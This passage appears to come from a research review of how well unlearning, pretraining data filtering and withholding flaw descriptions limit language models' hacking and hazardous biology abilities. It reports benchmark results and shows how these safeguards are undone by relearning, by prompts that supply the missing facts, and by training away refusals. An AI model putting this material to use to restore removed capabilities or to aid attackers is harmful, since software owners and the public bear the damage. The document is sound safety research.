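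Three older methods did worse on Zephyr. They left its WMDP-Cyber score between 35% and 40% and still cut its overall MMLU score to between 41% and 51%.

RMU removed most of the models' above-chance accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions, and lowered their general knowledge scores only a little. College computer science scores fell modestly, but computer security scores fell much further, by 38 points for Yi. Virology scores fell just as badly, to the level of guessing in two of the models, so these results are no evidence that unlearning suits cybersecurity less well than biology.

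Li and colleagues warned that knowledge, particularly in cybersecurity, is often dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harm, and that "unlearning such knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers". They suggested giving the public the unlearned model and approved users, such as security professionals, the original.

### What a low score measures

Some WMDP-Cyber questions are not about hacking. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) rated a sample of 128 questions by hand and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. Two of the 20 asked about everyday Linux commands, one for changing a file's permissions and the other for compressing files.

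A model that had forgotten all the dangerous material and nothing else should still get many of those 20 right. Easley and Farquhar were working with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model that scored 58% on the full test. They assumed that it would guess on the 108 dangerous questions and keep its usual 58% on the other 20:

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30

If the model knew all 20 harmless answers, it would score 37%. The researchers therefore set a target of 30% to 37% instead of 25%, and their own unlearning method brought Gemma's score to 37%.

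Applying the same formula to the three models that Li and colleagues treated gives floors of about 28.0%, 28.9% and 29.2%. RMU lowered their scores to 28.2%, 29.0% and 30.8%, which are between 0.1 and 1.6 points above those floors. Easley and Farquhar thought the harmless questions were easier than average, which would put the true floors higher. If so, RMU probably removed some harmless basic knowledge too, which fits the fall in computer security. The floors are approximate, since a sample of 128 is compatible with a harmless share of anywhere from about 10% to 23%. A stricter definition of dangerous would also raise the floors.

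A model that scores at the floor may still be able to hack. Each four-choice question takes one step and includes the right answer among the options, whereas breaking into a system takes many steps, most of which can go wrong, and an attacker who forgets what a tool does can read its manual. Li and colleagues noted that a model with a high score may know the facts but be unable to combine them into an attack. They took a low score, however, as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help.

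They checked this inference for biology but not for cybersecurity. Zephyr's score fell on the public biology questions and also on 122 that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. The later unlearning studies also scored answers to questions, and none reported giving an unlearned model a flawed program to attack. The danger from a novice who rents an AI agent depends on p, the chance that one run produces a working exploit. These studies don't show how far p fell, because they measured only how many facts a model lost. They also used fairly small models, which might have failed at a realistic attack even before unlearning.

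### What survived and what else was lost

In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) suspected that a falling average score could hide knowledge that survived unlearning. They built a larger test, UNCD-Cyber, with about 34,000 questions on attack techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue. Another 2,000 or so cover ordinary computer science. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions, and seven doctoral students in computer science checked them. To analyse the answers, Lang and colleagues borrowed a technique from education research that uses a pupil's right and wrong answers to estimate which topics the pupil has mastered.

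They ran eight unlearning methods on two models. The simplest, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training, so that the model becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) is a gentler relative of it. Researchers often combine either one with ordinary training on harmless text. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B, in percent correct:

| Method | Attack techniques | Computer science | General knowledge (MMLU) |
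|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 57.2 | 62.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.9 | 16.0 | 28.6 |
| Gradient ascent with harmless text | 16.8 | 30.2 | 59.8 |
| NPO with harmless text | 50.1 | 55.3 | 60.0 |
| RMU | 58.7 | 56.6 | 61.1 |

Gradient ascent alone ruined the model. Adding harmless text preserved almost all of its general knowledge, but its computer science score still fell by nearly half. This is the clearest sign in these studies that hacking knowledge and computer science are hard to separate. The two methods that spared computer science, NPO with harmless text and RMU, removed little of the hacking knowledge. RMU had been very effective on WMDP-Cyber but lowered the hacking score by only three points here, though Lang and colleagues used reports on real attacks, rather than GitHub passages, as the text to unlearn.

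The topic-by-topic analysis also found that some attack knowledge survived unlearning. After gradient ascent with harmless text, Llama scored below chance overall but retained some knowledge of "collection", the gathering of a victim's data before stealing it. After NPO with harmless text, it kept most of its knowledge of reconnaissance, which is less surprising because it still answered half of all the attack questions correctly.

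The pattern Lang and colleagues reported might come from the methods available in early 2025, and a newer comparison partly supports this. *AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind WMDP, compared eleven methods on Zephyr-7B. Gradient ascent cut the model's college computer science score from 50% to 15%, but it cut everything else too. Adding harmless text to the training kept computer science at 49% and preserved general knowledge, but computer security still dropped from 65% to 37%. NPO and its variants barely lowered the WMDP-Cyber score.

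Their own method did far better. It penalises training steps in which forgetting and retaining would change the weights in opposite directions, and trains the model against an artificial attacker that alters its activations to recover the forgotten answers. The model's score on WMDP-Cyber fell from 44.0% to 25.3%, while its score rose from 50% to 51% in college computer science and from 65% to 68% in computer security. If other groups get the same result, models can unlearn hacking facts without losing related knowledge.

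That figure calls for caution because it comes from the method's inventors and a single small model. The MMLU security exam has a hundred questions, so the gain amounts to three. The score of 25.3% is below the floor of about 28% for Zephyr, which suggests that the model lost harmless shell commands as well as harmful ones, though it did slightly better on computer security. The RMU scores in the comparison match the 2024 figures to the decimal, so they are hardly an independent replication.

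### Keeping the knowledge and marking it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, tried to control hazardous knowledge without removing it, using a method they called *token inoculation*. In a further round of pretraining, they put a special marker in front of each hazardous sentence. They then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. The company running the model keeps the marker secret, so the public gets refusals.

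In biology, it lowered the WMDP score of Qwen2.5-14B, an open Chinese model, from 79.2% to 17.9%. The model's average on general and neighbouring subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training only on refusals lowered the WMDP score to 1.9%, but the model then refused so many harmless questions that its average on the other subjects fell to 47.9%.

Lee and colleagues changed their training data for cybersecurity because they judged that benign knowledge lies closer to hazardous knowledge in security than in biology, so the model would otherwise tend to refuse harmless security questions too. For biology, the pretraining text consisted of 5,000 biology documents from the WMDP collection and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with no harmless biology added. For cybersecurity, it consisted of 849 hacking documents, 15,272 Wikipedia articles and 4,173 documents of harmless security text. They also added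 2,979 harmless security questions to the later training. They described no cybersecurity run without these additions, so the need for them remains a judgement and the size of their effect is unknown. With the additions, they reported a better balance of safety and usefulness than any rival method over the range they covered.

The words they used to find hazardous passages show how close the two kinds of text are. A sentence counted as practical hacking material if it contained terms from a list that included the names of common machine instructions and of everyday functions in the C programming language, such as *printf*, which nearly every C programmer uses to print text on the screen. The biology list has a milder form of the same problem, since it includes *plasmid* and *CRISPR*, ordinary words in any genetics laboratory.

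Their biology experiments also give a reason to distrust multiple-choice scores. When the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options, RMU lowered the share of correct answers from 42.7% to 8.4%. Three AI judges then looked for usable detail, such as procedures or quantities, and at least one judge found some in 13.8% of the RMU model's answers. On the 142 most hazardous questions, the figure was 38.7%, against 88.7% for the untreated model. The judges could not tell whether the detail was accurate, but a model that fails a multiple-choice question may still write something an attacker could use.

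### Harmful abilities from harmless parts

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (January 2025), Fazl Barez and colleagues raise a deeper objection. A single fact tends to have a fairly definite place in the model, but if capabilities arise from combinations of basic competencies, a harmful capability may arise from pieces of knowledge that are each harmless. Their cybersecurity example is a model that rebuilds security exploits by combining basic programming concepts. A developer could delete every passage about exploits and still leave that model with the knowledge it needs to rebuild them.

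The argument rests on other people's results, since its proponents reported no experiments of their own. Lang and colleagues' figures fit it well, because the methods that removed most of the hacking knowledge also removed a good deal of computer science knowledge. The figures in *AGTAO* look like a counterexample, since the method removed the hazardous answers and kept the rest, but they are compatible with the argument. WMDP-Cyber largely measures what a model knows, and the argument allows that knowledge can be removed. Zephyr also kept its computer science score, so it still had the harmless knowledge from which, on this view, a model could rebuild what it had lost.

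Barez and colleagues' argument is hard to refute with quiz scores. If unlearning damages a model's knowledge of computer science, that knowledge is entangled with hacking, and if it doesn't, the model has kept the general knowledge that hacking requires. To settle the question, researchers would have to give the original and unlearned models a programming environment and a flawed program, and compare how often each exploits the flaw. If unlearning sharply reduced the success rate but left ordinary programming ability intact, Barez and colleagues would be wrong about cybersecurity.

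The argument also applies beyond cybersecurity. Its other main example is a model that finds a new route to a dangerous chemical after losing the known one. The argument therefore cannot explain by itself why hacking should be harder to unlearn than biology. One likely difference is that a model can run a program and see at once whether an exploit works, while checking a guess about a virus requires a laboratory. This makes combining harmless parts by trial and error much easier in computing.

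Unlearning may also harm defenders, because a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to notice them or to avoid them in the code it writes. RMU lowered models' computer security scores, which makes this plausible, but none of these studies measured how secure the unlearned models' code was.

### Relearning

Unlearned knowledge often returns if somebody trains the model further. Li and colleagues applied the first release of their method to Mistral-7B, and the model's WMDP-Cyber score recovered when they trained it on the same hacking passages they had used for forgetting. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* cites experiments in which training on a small amount of harmless, unrelated text brought hazardous knowledge back. Unrelated text can't teach a model how to hack, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Li and colleagues suspected that RMU,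 which changes only three layers, also leaves knowledge in the weights, and Easley and Farquhar conceded that their method might make knowledge inexpressible without removing it.

A company that keeps its weights private can largely avoid the problem by applying unlearning last, after any extra training that a customer has ordered. A developer that publishes its weights cannot control what training follows. Restoring an unlearned model's hacking answers can take very little effort. The passages that restored Mistral's score came from GitHub, where anyone can look for similar text. Filtering the data before training is meant to leave less for an attacker to recover.

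## How much models depended on being told the flaw, 2024 and 2025

The unlearning studies removed knowledge from a model and then quizzed it. A more direct way to measure how much specifics matter is to give an unaltered model a flawed program to attack and compare how often it succeeds with and without a description of the flaw. If the danger lies in specifics, success should fall sharply without the description, and it did in most such tests from 2024 and 2025.

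### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues collected 15 N-days in open-source software, including website plugins and Python packages. Fourteen came from the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of known flaws, and one from an academic paper. They rebuilt the flawed software on isolated machines and had an agent try to exploit it. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-4, connected by a 91-line program to a web browser, a search engine, a command line and a file editor.

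GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when it could read the CVE description and one (7%) when it could not. A flaw counted as exploited if any of five attempts worked. A single attempt with the description succeeded 40% of the time, still far above the 7% for five attempts without it.

With only 15 flaws tested, a standard estimate puts the true success rate anywhere from about 62% to 96% with the description, and from about 1% to 30% without it. Those ranges don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. It is less clear whether these flaws resemble the ones attackers care about, because Fang and colleagues could only use open-source programs whose flaws they managed to reproduce, and many of these were small web applications.

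Critics also objected that working exploits for many of the flaws were already on the web, where the agent could find them with its search engine. GPT-4 exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after its training data ended, so it can't have learned all the exploits in training, but it could have looked them up. Fang and colleagues left their prompt out of the paper at OpenAI's request and offered it only to people who asked, which made the experiment harder to check.

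If GPT-4 was copying published exploits, its 87% success rate is poor evidence that it could write its own. The result would still be good evidence that GPT-4 depended on being told the flaw, because it would have needed the description to know which exploit to search for.

The description also seems to have done more than point to the flaw. Without it, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of those five. If GPT-4 had needed only to know which flaw to attack, it should have exploited about four of them, given its 87% success rate with the description. So it probably also needed the technical details in the description, or the flaw's name to find somebody else's exploit. (One related figure looks wrong. Fang and colleagues report that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the flaws that postdated its training, but no whole number out of 11 gives that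 percentage. Five out of nine does.)

Part of the failure came from the agent's design. Without a description, it would list several types of attack, choose one, and keep trying variations on it without returning to the others. Fang and colleagues expected that adding a planner and helper agents would improve this. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the same group later used teams of agents that passed messages to one another to exploit flaws nobody had described to them. The 7% therefore applies to GPT-4 in one simple agent, and a better-designed agent could raise it.

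These results also allow a rough estimate of regeneration cost. With the description, an attempt cost $3.52 on average and 40% of attempts succeeded, so an exploit cost $8.80. Without it, GPT-4 succeeded on one flaw, so between one and five of its 75 attempts worked. If those attempts cost about the same, an exploit cost between $53 and $264, or six to thirty times as much. Nearly all attackers could still afford that. But the average is misleading for anyone who needs a particular exploit, because all five attempts failed on each of the other 14 flaws, and there is no way to tell whether more attempts would have worked or how many it would have taken.

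### CyberGym, from bare code to the patch

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a test a hundred times larger, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually fuzzes such projects, and nearly all are memory-handling errors in C or C++ programs. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the unpatched version of the program but not the patched one, which shows that it hit the intended flaw. Crashing a program is only an early part of exploit development, and no task requires the agent to take control of a machine.

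The benchmark has four levels, each of which adds information to the one before. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, at all four:

| Level | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's code before the patch | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also a record of where in the code the program crashed | 13.1% |
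| 3 | Also the patch and the patched code | 17.1% |

The typical description gives the flaw's type, cause and rough location in 24 words, and the typical program has about 387,000 lines. The description nearly tripled the success rate, and all the information together raised it almost fivefold. Memory of published write-ups probably had little effect on the result. At level 0, GPT-4.1 succeeded on five of the 142 flaws that became public after its training data ended, or 3.5%, the same as its overall rate at that level.

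GPT-4.1 still failed 83% of the time at level 3, where it had everything a human attacker could learn from a patch, so it lacked skill as well as information. On level 1, its best success rate was 43.5%, for flaws that needed an input of fewer than ten bytes. The rate fell below 8% when the input had to be longer than 100 bytes, as in about two-thirds of the tasks. Knowing which function contains the mistake does not help much if the agent then has to construct a long, valid video file to reach it. The task is hard for people too. Wang and colleagues cite research in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. Fang and colleagues had allowed half an hour when they estimated the cost of human labour at $25 per exploit.

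The level 0 score understates the danger because it counts only the flaw that the patch fixed, while an attacker can use any flaw in the program. Without the description (level 0), GPT-4.1 triggered slightly more crashes in *patched* programs than with it, presumably because it was exploring more freely. Withholding the description therefore made the described flaw harder to find, but it didn't stop the agent from finding others.

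Wang and colleagues then ran two models on the latest versions of 431 projects without describing any flaws to them. GPT-4.1 found seven zero-days, and GPT-5, released four months later, found 22, including four of GPT-4.1's seven. That overlap is high compared with the 6% to 13% rediscovery rates in the 2017 studies of human researchers, but the sample is tiny and both models used the same agent program on the same projects. If models do tend to find the same flaws, keeping one secret will protect people for less time than it used to.

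### BountyBench, from no hint to a full report

Many companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws in their software. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 flaws from 25 real systems, for which finders had received bounties of between $10 and $30,485. Most of the flaws became public in 2024 or 2025. The study tested eight agents, with up to three attempts per task, and used four levels of information.

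One of the flaws, in the developer platform Lunary, let any user delete another organisation's projects because the program never checked who owned them. At the lowest level of information, the agent received the code, a running copy of the system and some ordinary user accounts, with no hint about the flaw. The second level added the flaw's class from a standard list of software weaknesses, in this case roughly that a user could get past a permission check by changing an identifier. The third added the title of the bounty report, which mentioned deleting projects. The fourth gave the agent the whole report, which typically included steps for reproducing the flaw.

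These are the success rates at the two extremes:

| Agent | No hint | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% |
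| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% |

The average rises from about 4% to about 47%, a gap nearly as wide as the one Fang and colleagues found, on more flaws and with agents from four companies. The published abstract by Zhang and colleagues lists a lower minimum for the custom agents, 17.5%, which would narrow the gap slightly. Memory again explains little of the success without hints, because $7,920 of the $9,700 in bounties for flaws the agents found at that level was for flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

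Some of the gap comes from things other than the description. With the full report, agents also received any details they needed for the attack, such as the identifier of the project to delete, and a script that defined what counted as success. At the lowest level they had to work all of this out, and they usually got no credit for finding a flaw that Zhang and colleagues had not already catalogued. The two columns therefore show results on somewhat different tasks.

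GPT-4.1 appears in both benchmarks. The full report raised its score here from 0% to 55%, while the patch raised its score in CyberGym from 3.5% to 17.1%. The benchmarks use different programs, but they also give the agent different information. A CyberGym description gives the location of the mistake and leaves the agent to build the input that triggers it. A good bounty report also explains how to trigger the flaw, so the agent has much less exploit development left to do. Withholding a full report therefore protects people more than withholding a one-sentence summary.

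Telling the eight agents a flaw's class almost doubled the value of the flaws they found, from $9,700 to $18,705. But this hint is nearly impossible to withhold, because the standard list has fewer than 1,000 classes and an attacker with enough money can run an agent once for each. Zhang and colleagues described these repeated runs as a way of converting more computing into more discoveries.

Zhang and colleagues also gave agents details of each flaw and asked them to fix it. Codex CLI fixed 90% of the flaws with either model, but exploited only 47.5% with one and 32.5% with the other. It refused 11% to 14% of the time, which may account for a little of the difference. The custom agents were no better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Still, the results revive an argument from the dispute over full disclosure, because a detailed report that helps an agent attack a program can also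 help one repair it.

### Information without skill

The same experiments show that specifics do little for a model that can't use them. Fang and colleagues also gave the CVE descriptions to GPT-3.5 and eight open models, and none of them exploited any of the flaws. In CyberGym, models that received identical descriptions scored between 0.1% and 22.0% at level 1. The lowest score belonged to SWE-Gym-32B, a fairly small model that its developers had tuned for ordinary software repair. GPT-5 scored highest, on a sample of 300 tasks, when allowed to reason at length before acting; with minimal reasoning, it scored 7.7%. Extra reasoning thus nearly tripled its score, about the same gain as the description gave GPT-4.1.

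A model can also have general knowledge of security without being able to hack. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compared Amazon's largest model at the time with its predecessor, Nova Pro. Both models answered public sets of questions on topics such as types of flaw and safe programming. They also attempted 40 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver attacks a deliberately flawed program or puzzle to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Nova Premier did clearly better than Nova Pro on the questions, but no better on the exercises.

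Krishna and colleagues described six of its attempts. It solved an easy one, which required noticing that a program was compressed and unpacking it. In the other five it recognised the weakness and had a sensible plan, but never finished. For example, it worked out how to rebuild a damaged encryption key but didn't do the arithmetic.

Amazon's content filters were on, which makes the results harder to interpret. In one of the five failures, a filter stopped the model just before it produced the exploit. Krishna and colleagues suspected that safety training also explained some of the others, including the encryption puzzles. That is possible, but the last few lines of arithmetic in a puzzle would be an odd point for safety training to interfere, and a lack of skill seems at least as likely. Amazon was testing whether the model was safe to release with its safeguards, so we can't tell from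 the evaluation how well it would have hacked without them.

The result still supports the doubts about judging unlearning by quiz scores. If a model can learn a lot more about security without getting better at hacking, another model may well forget a lot without getting worse at it. Amazon's biology tests showed the opposite mismatch, with Nova Premier gaining only two points on the WMDP biology questions but 14 on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

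### What this could settle by the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, it was reasonable to believe that the models then available still depended heavily on being told the specifics of a flaw. Withholding a description cut success by a factor of about three in CyberGym and about twelve in the other two studies, even though the three studies used different kinds of software and counted success differently. Keeping an exploit or a detailed report private that year probably kept it from most people who relied on an AI agent to do the work.

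This finding is weaker than the view that the danger lies in specific exploits, which also predicts that an attacker without the exploit will keep failing even with more time and money. None of these studies gave agents much of either. Fang and colleagues allowed five attempts, Zhang and colleagues allowed three, and Wang and colleagues stopped their agents after 100 steps. More steps would probably not have helped much, since most successes in CyberGym came before step 80, but more attempts might have. A full run of CyberGym costs about $3,000 with a model that doesn't reason at length, or about $2 per task. At that price, if attempts are independent, GPT-4.1 would produce a crash for about $57 without the description of the flaw (level 0) and $21 with it (level 1), a difference of $36.

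As before, treating attempts as independent is generous, because GPT-4.1 may solve a few easy tasks every time and the rest never. No one ran enough attempts to find out. The answer matters more to a spy who needs a way into one particular system, and might face a task the model can never do, than to a criminal who will take any vulnerable machine and can stick to the easy flaws.

A more basic reason these tests couldn't settle the question for more skilled models is that the gap between the two success rates depends on the model as well as the description. A weak model fails with or without the description, so there is no gap. A somewhat better one, like GPT-4 in 2024, can use the description but can't succeed without it, so the gap is widest. Once a model succeeds nearly every time with the description, further skill can only raise its success rate without it, so the gap has to shrink.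 The agents of 2025 were mostly in the middle of this range. GPT-5 found 22 zero-days, three times as many as GPT-4.1 had found a few months earlier, a sign that unaided discovery was already improving.

Scores near zero also give little warning of later gains. An agent that finds none of 40 flaws could have no ability to find them, or it could have a real success rate of up to about 7% and score much higher with the next model generation. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 83.1% on CyberGym, and several companies have since reported more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. Nearly all of these scores are from level 1, where the model is given a description of the flaw, so they do not show how much newer models still need one. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) replaced the old test with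 one of 920 flaws that also covers finding and repairing the flaw. By then, some models were already finding and exploiting flaws without hints.

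## Why biology looked easier to filter than cybersecurity, August 2025 to early 2026

Some researchers tried to stop models from learning dangerous subjects. They mostly worked on biology, or on medicine as a harmless stand-in. In August 2025, two groups reported some success from deleting hazardous text before training, and filtering began to look like a practical safeguard, but nobody published a similar result for hacking.

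### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the open-model group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. They worried mainly about models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can't recall such a model or watch how people use it.

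Their filter had two stages. The first was a list of about 6,000 terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents WMDP's makers had marked as hazardous. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier, a model that only sorts text into categories, identified which of the rest actually dealt with hazardous biology. Running it took less than 1% of the computing that training took. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more of the terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

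O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, but found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far better than guessing. So they made two corrected versions of the test. The first drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model judges each answer separately without seeing the others. The filtered models scored fairly close to guessing on the first version and no better than guessing on the second. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading barely changed, though the strictest filter slightly lowered general knowledge.

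Unlearning had also produced low scores, so it matters more that the effect of filtering lasted. After 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, the filtered models had improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. The team also tested *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its own internal activity on hazardous text. It had done about as well as filtering before the extra training, but its effect disappeared early on, even when that training used only Wikipedia articles. The filtered models learned no hazardous biology from Wikipedia, presumably because their weights contained little of it to recover.

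This would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can easily run several thousand more. They thought finding good training text would be harder, since WMDP had been expensive to make. In EleutherAI's shorter summary of the work, *Deep Ignorance*, the group hoped only to resist attackers who lack data. Someone restoring hacking knowledge would have less trouble, since text about hacking is easy to find on GitHub.

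Filtering removed facts from the models but not their ability to read and use those facts when a prompt supplied them, which was a clear weakness. The team had another model write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models scored close to chance when they saw only the questions, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking blocked this use of the abstracts, but further training combined with supplied abstracts beat every defence the team tried.

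All of these models were weak by commercial standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the public biology questions, and did not teach any of them to follow instructions or use tools. The study is good evidence that a filter can keep facts out of a small model's weights, but it doesn't show whether a much stronger model would work out the missing facts.

### Smaller and larger effects

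*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described a similar Anthropic experiment, published the same month, on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the researchers trained pairs of models, one with the high-scoring documents and one without. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its 8.7-point lead over guessing. Scores on code, prose and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

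Anthropic's filtering therefore left two-thirds of the measured knowledge in place, while O'Brien and colleagues' models kept very little. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues risked deleting too little, picking a threshold at which harmless abilities did not suffer, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately deleted too much and made up for it by adding scientific documents that their classifier had cleared.

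Chen and colleagues also found it hard to specify what counts as harmful. Their most accurate classifier on test documents was a large model following written rules. But when they added it as a second check on the filter, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. They suspected that real web pages differed too much from the test documents, which a model had written.

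*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, tested removing single tokens from training data instead of whole documents. When a harmless article contains one dangerous paragraph, a document filter must either remove the whole article or leave the paragraph in. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology knowledge. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing, compared with about one 30th for document filtering. It scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

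The figure of 7,000 corresponds to only a moderate gap in the quality of predictions, because a model's predictions improve slowly as computing power grows. The trend across model sizes is more informative. Filtering had a larger effect on bigger models, from 61 million parameters to 1.8 billion, and commercial models are far bigger.

### How much further training undoes a filter

Later work is less encouraging about how long a filter lasts. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as the stand-in. They measured how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They also tested their own method, which adds *suppression* to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the deleted medical documents. The table shows the tokens needed,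 in millions, for their smallest and largest models. They tuned the settings for token filtering and suppression at the largest size.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1,030 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 |

For the larger model, 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, undid document filtering on this measure. In *Deep Ignorance*, 305 million tokens did not. The difference probably comes mostly from what the two teams measured. Predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model picks up quickly, while answering exam questions requires facts. An attacker needs far less text to teach a filtered model a subject's style and vocabulary than to teach it the facts.

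Suppression lasted about twenty times longer than filtering alone in the largest model, and its advantage grew with model size. It reduced general ability only slightly, and it reduced knowledge of biology much less than knowledge of medicine. Glarou and Jaggi named cyber misuse as one reason for the work, but they tested only medicine.

A biology model can also rebuild withheld material from harmless relatives, as Barez and colleagues feared would happen with exploits. Evo 2 is trained on genetic sequences instead of text, and its developers left out viruses that infect humans. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson trained it further on related viruses. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one chip, it could predict sequences from the excluded kind of virus about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. Even before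 this further training, its internal activity contained some useful information about viruses. Its predictions of how mutations affect a virus were still too poor for an attacker to rely on, with a correlation of only about 0.2.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models in years. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company screened their training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology. It reused GPT-4o's filters for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. The card describes no comparable filter for hacking, and the training data focused on science, general knowledge and coding.

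Before the release, OpenAI staff tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. They trained away the model's refusals, then trained it separately on biology and on hacking.

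In biology the training raised scores on many tests, mostly because the model no longer refused and had become better at using a web browser. The model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues also checked whether their filtering had any effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. The two did about equally well on biology. Halving the data seems to have done little, probably because the remaining half repeats many of the same facts. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that restoring the deleted documents might still have made the model more dangerous.

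For hacking, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises from public competitions. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. On simulated computer networks it solved nothing without hints, and OpenAI's o3 did as well or better on every test. Removing refusals and adding web browsing, the two changes that had helped most in biology, did not help here. The model had never refused the hacking tasks. It didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

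Most of its failures had little to do with security. It misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools, and gave up too early on approaches that were working. This is some of the best evidence from 2025 on what limited models at hacking. If they had lacked knowledge of exploits, training and browsing should have helped. They seem instead to have lacked the ability to complete long tasks, which developers were working hard to improve for ordinary customers.

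Two features of the experiment weaken this reading. To prevent cheating, Wallace and colleagues blocked every website that carried solutions to the exercises, which also removed much of what a real attacker would look for online. They also thought their training set was small and incomplete, with no real zero-days, for example. A better set might have shown that the model did lack some security knowledge.

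### Whether hazardous text is separate from useful text

O'Brien and colleagues suggested that filtering can remove precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but does badly against broad tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. A recipe for culturing a particular pathogen is precise knowledge, and so is the write-up of a particular exploit. But exploit writers pick up most of their skill from textbooks, bug reports and years of reading other people's corrections. A filter that deleted all of that would also delete material that teaches programming.

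A classifier can recognise text about security. *RedSage* (2026) describes a model that academics built for security work, using a classifier they trained to pick security text out of a huge web crawl. The resulting collection, which included some general text to stop the model from forgetting other subjects, came to about 46.8 billion tokens. A company could use the same kind of classifier to exclude security text from its training data. That would remove discussions of hacking, along with most advice on preventing it, but it would leave ordinary source code and the corrections that programmers make to it.

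Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, came closest to testing this. They trained models of 800 million parameters on web text, general research papers and ordinary code, plus up to four special collections: virology, nuclear physics, code in the rare programming language Lisp, and research papers on security, networking and operating systems. Models trained without these collections matched the general ability of an ordinary model given 99% as much training. Their predictions on the missing subjects were worse, and the gap widened with size in a series of models of up to 5 billion parameters.

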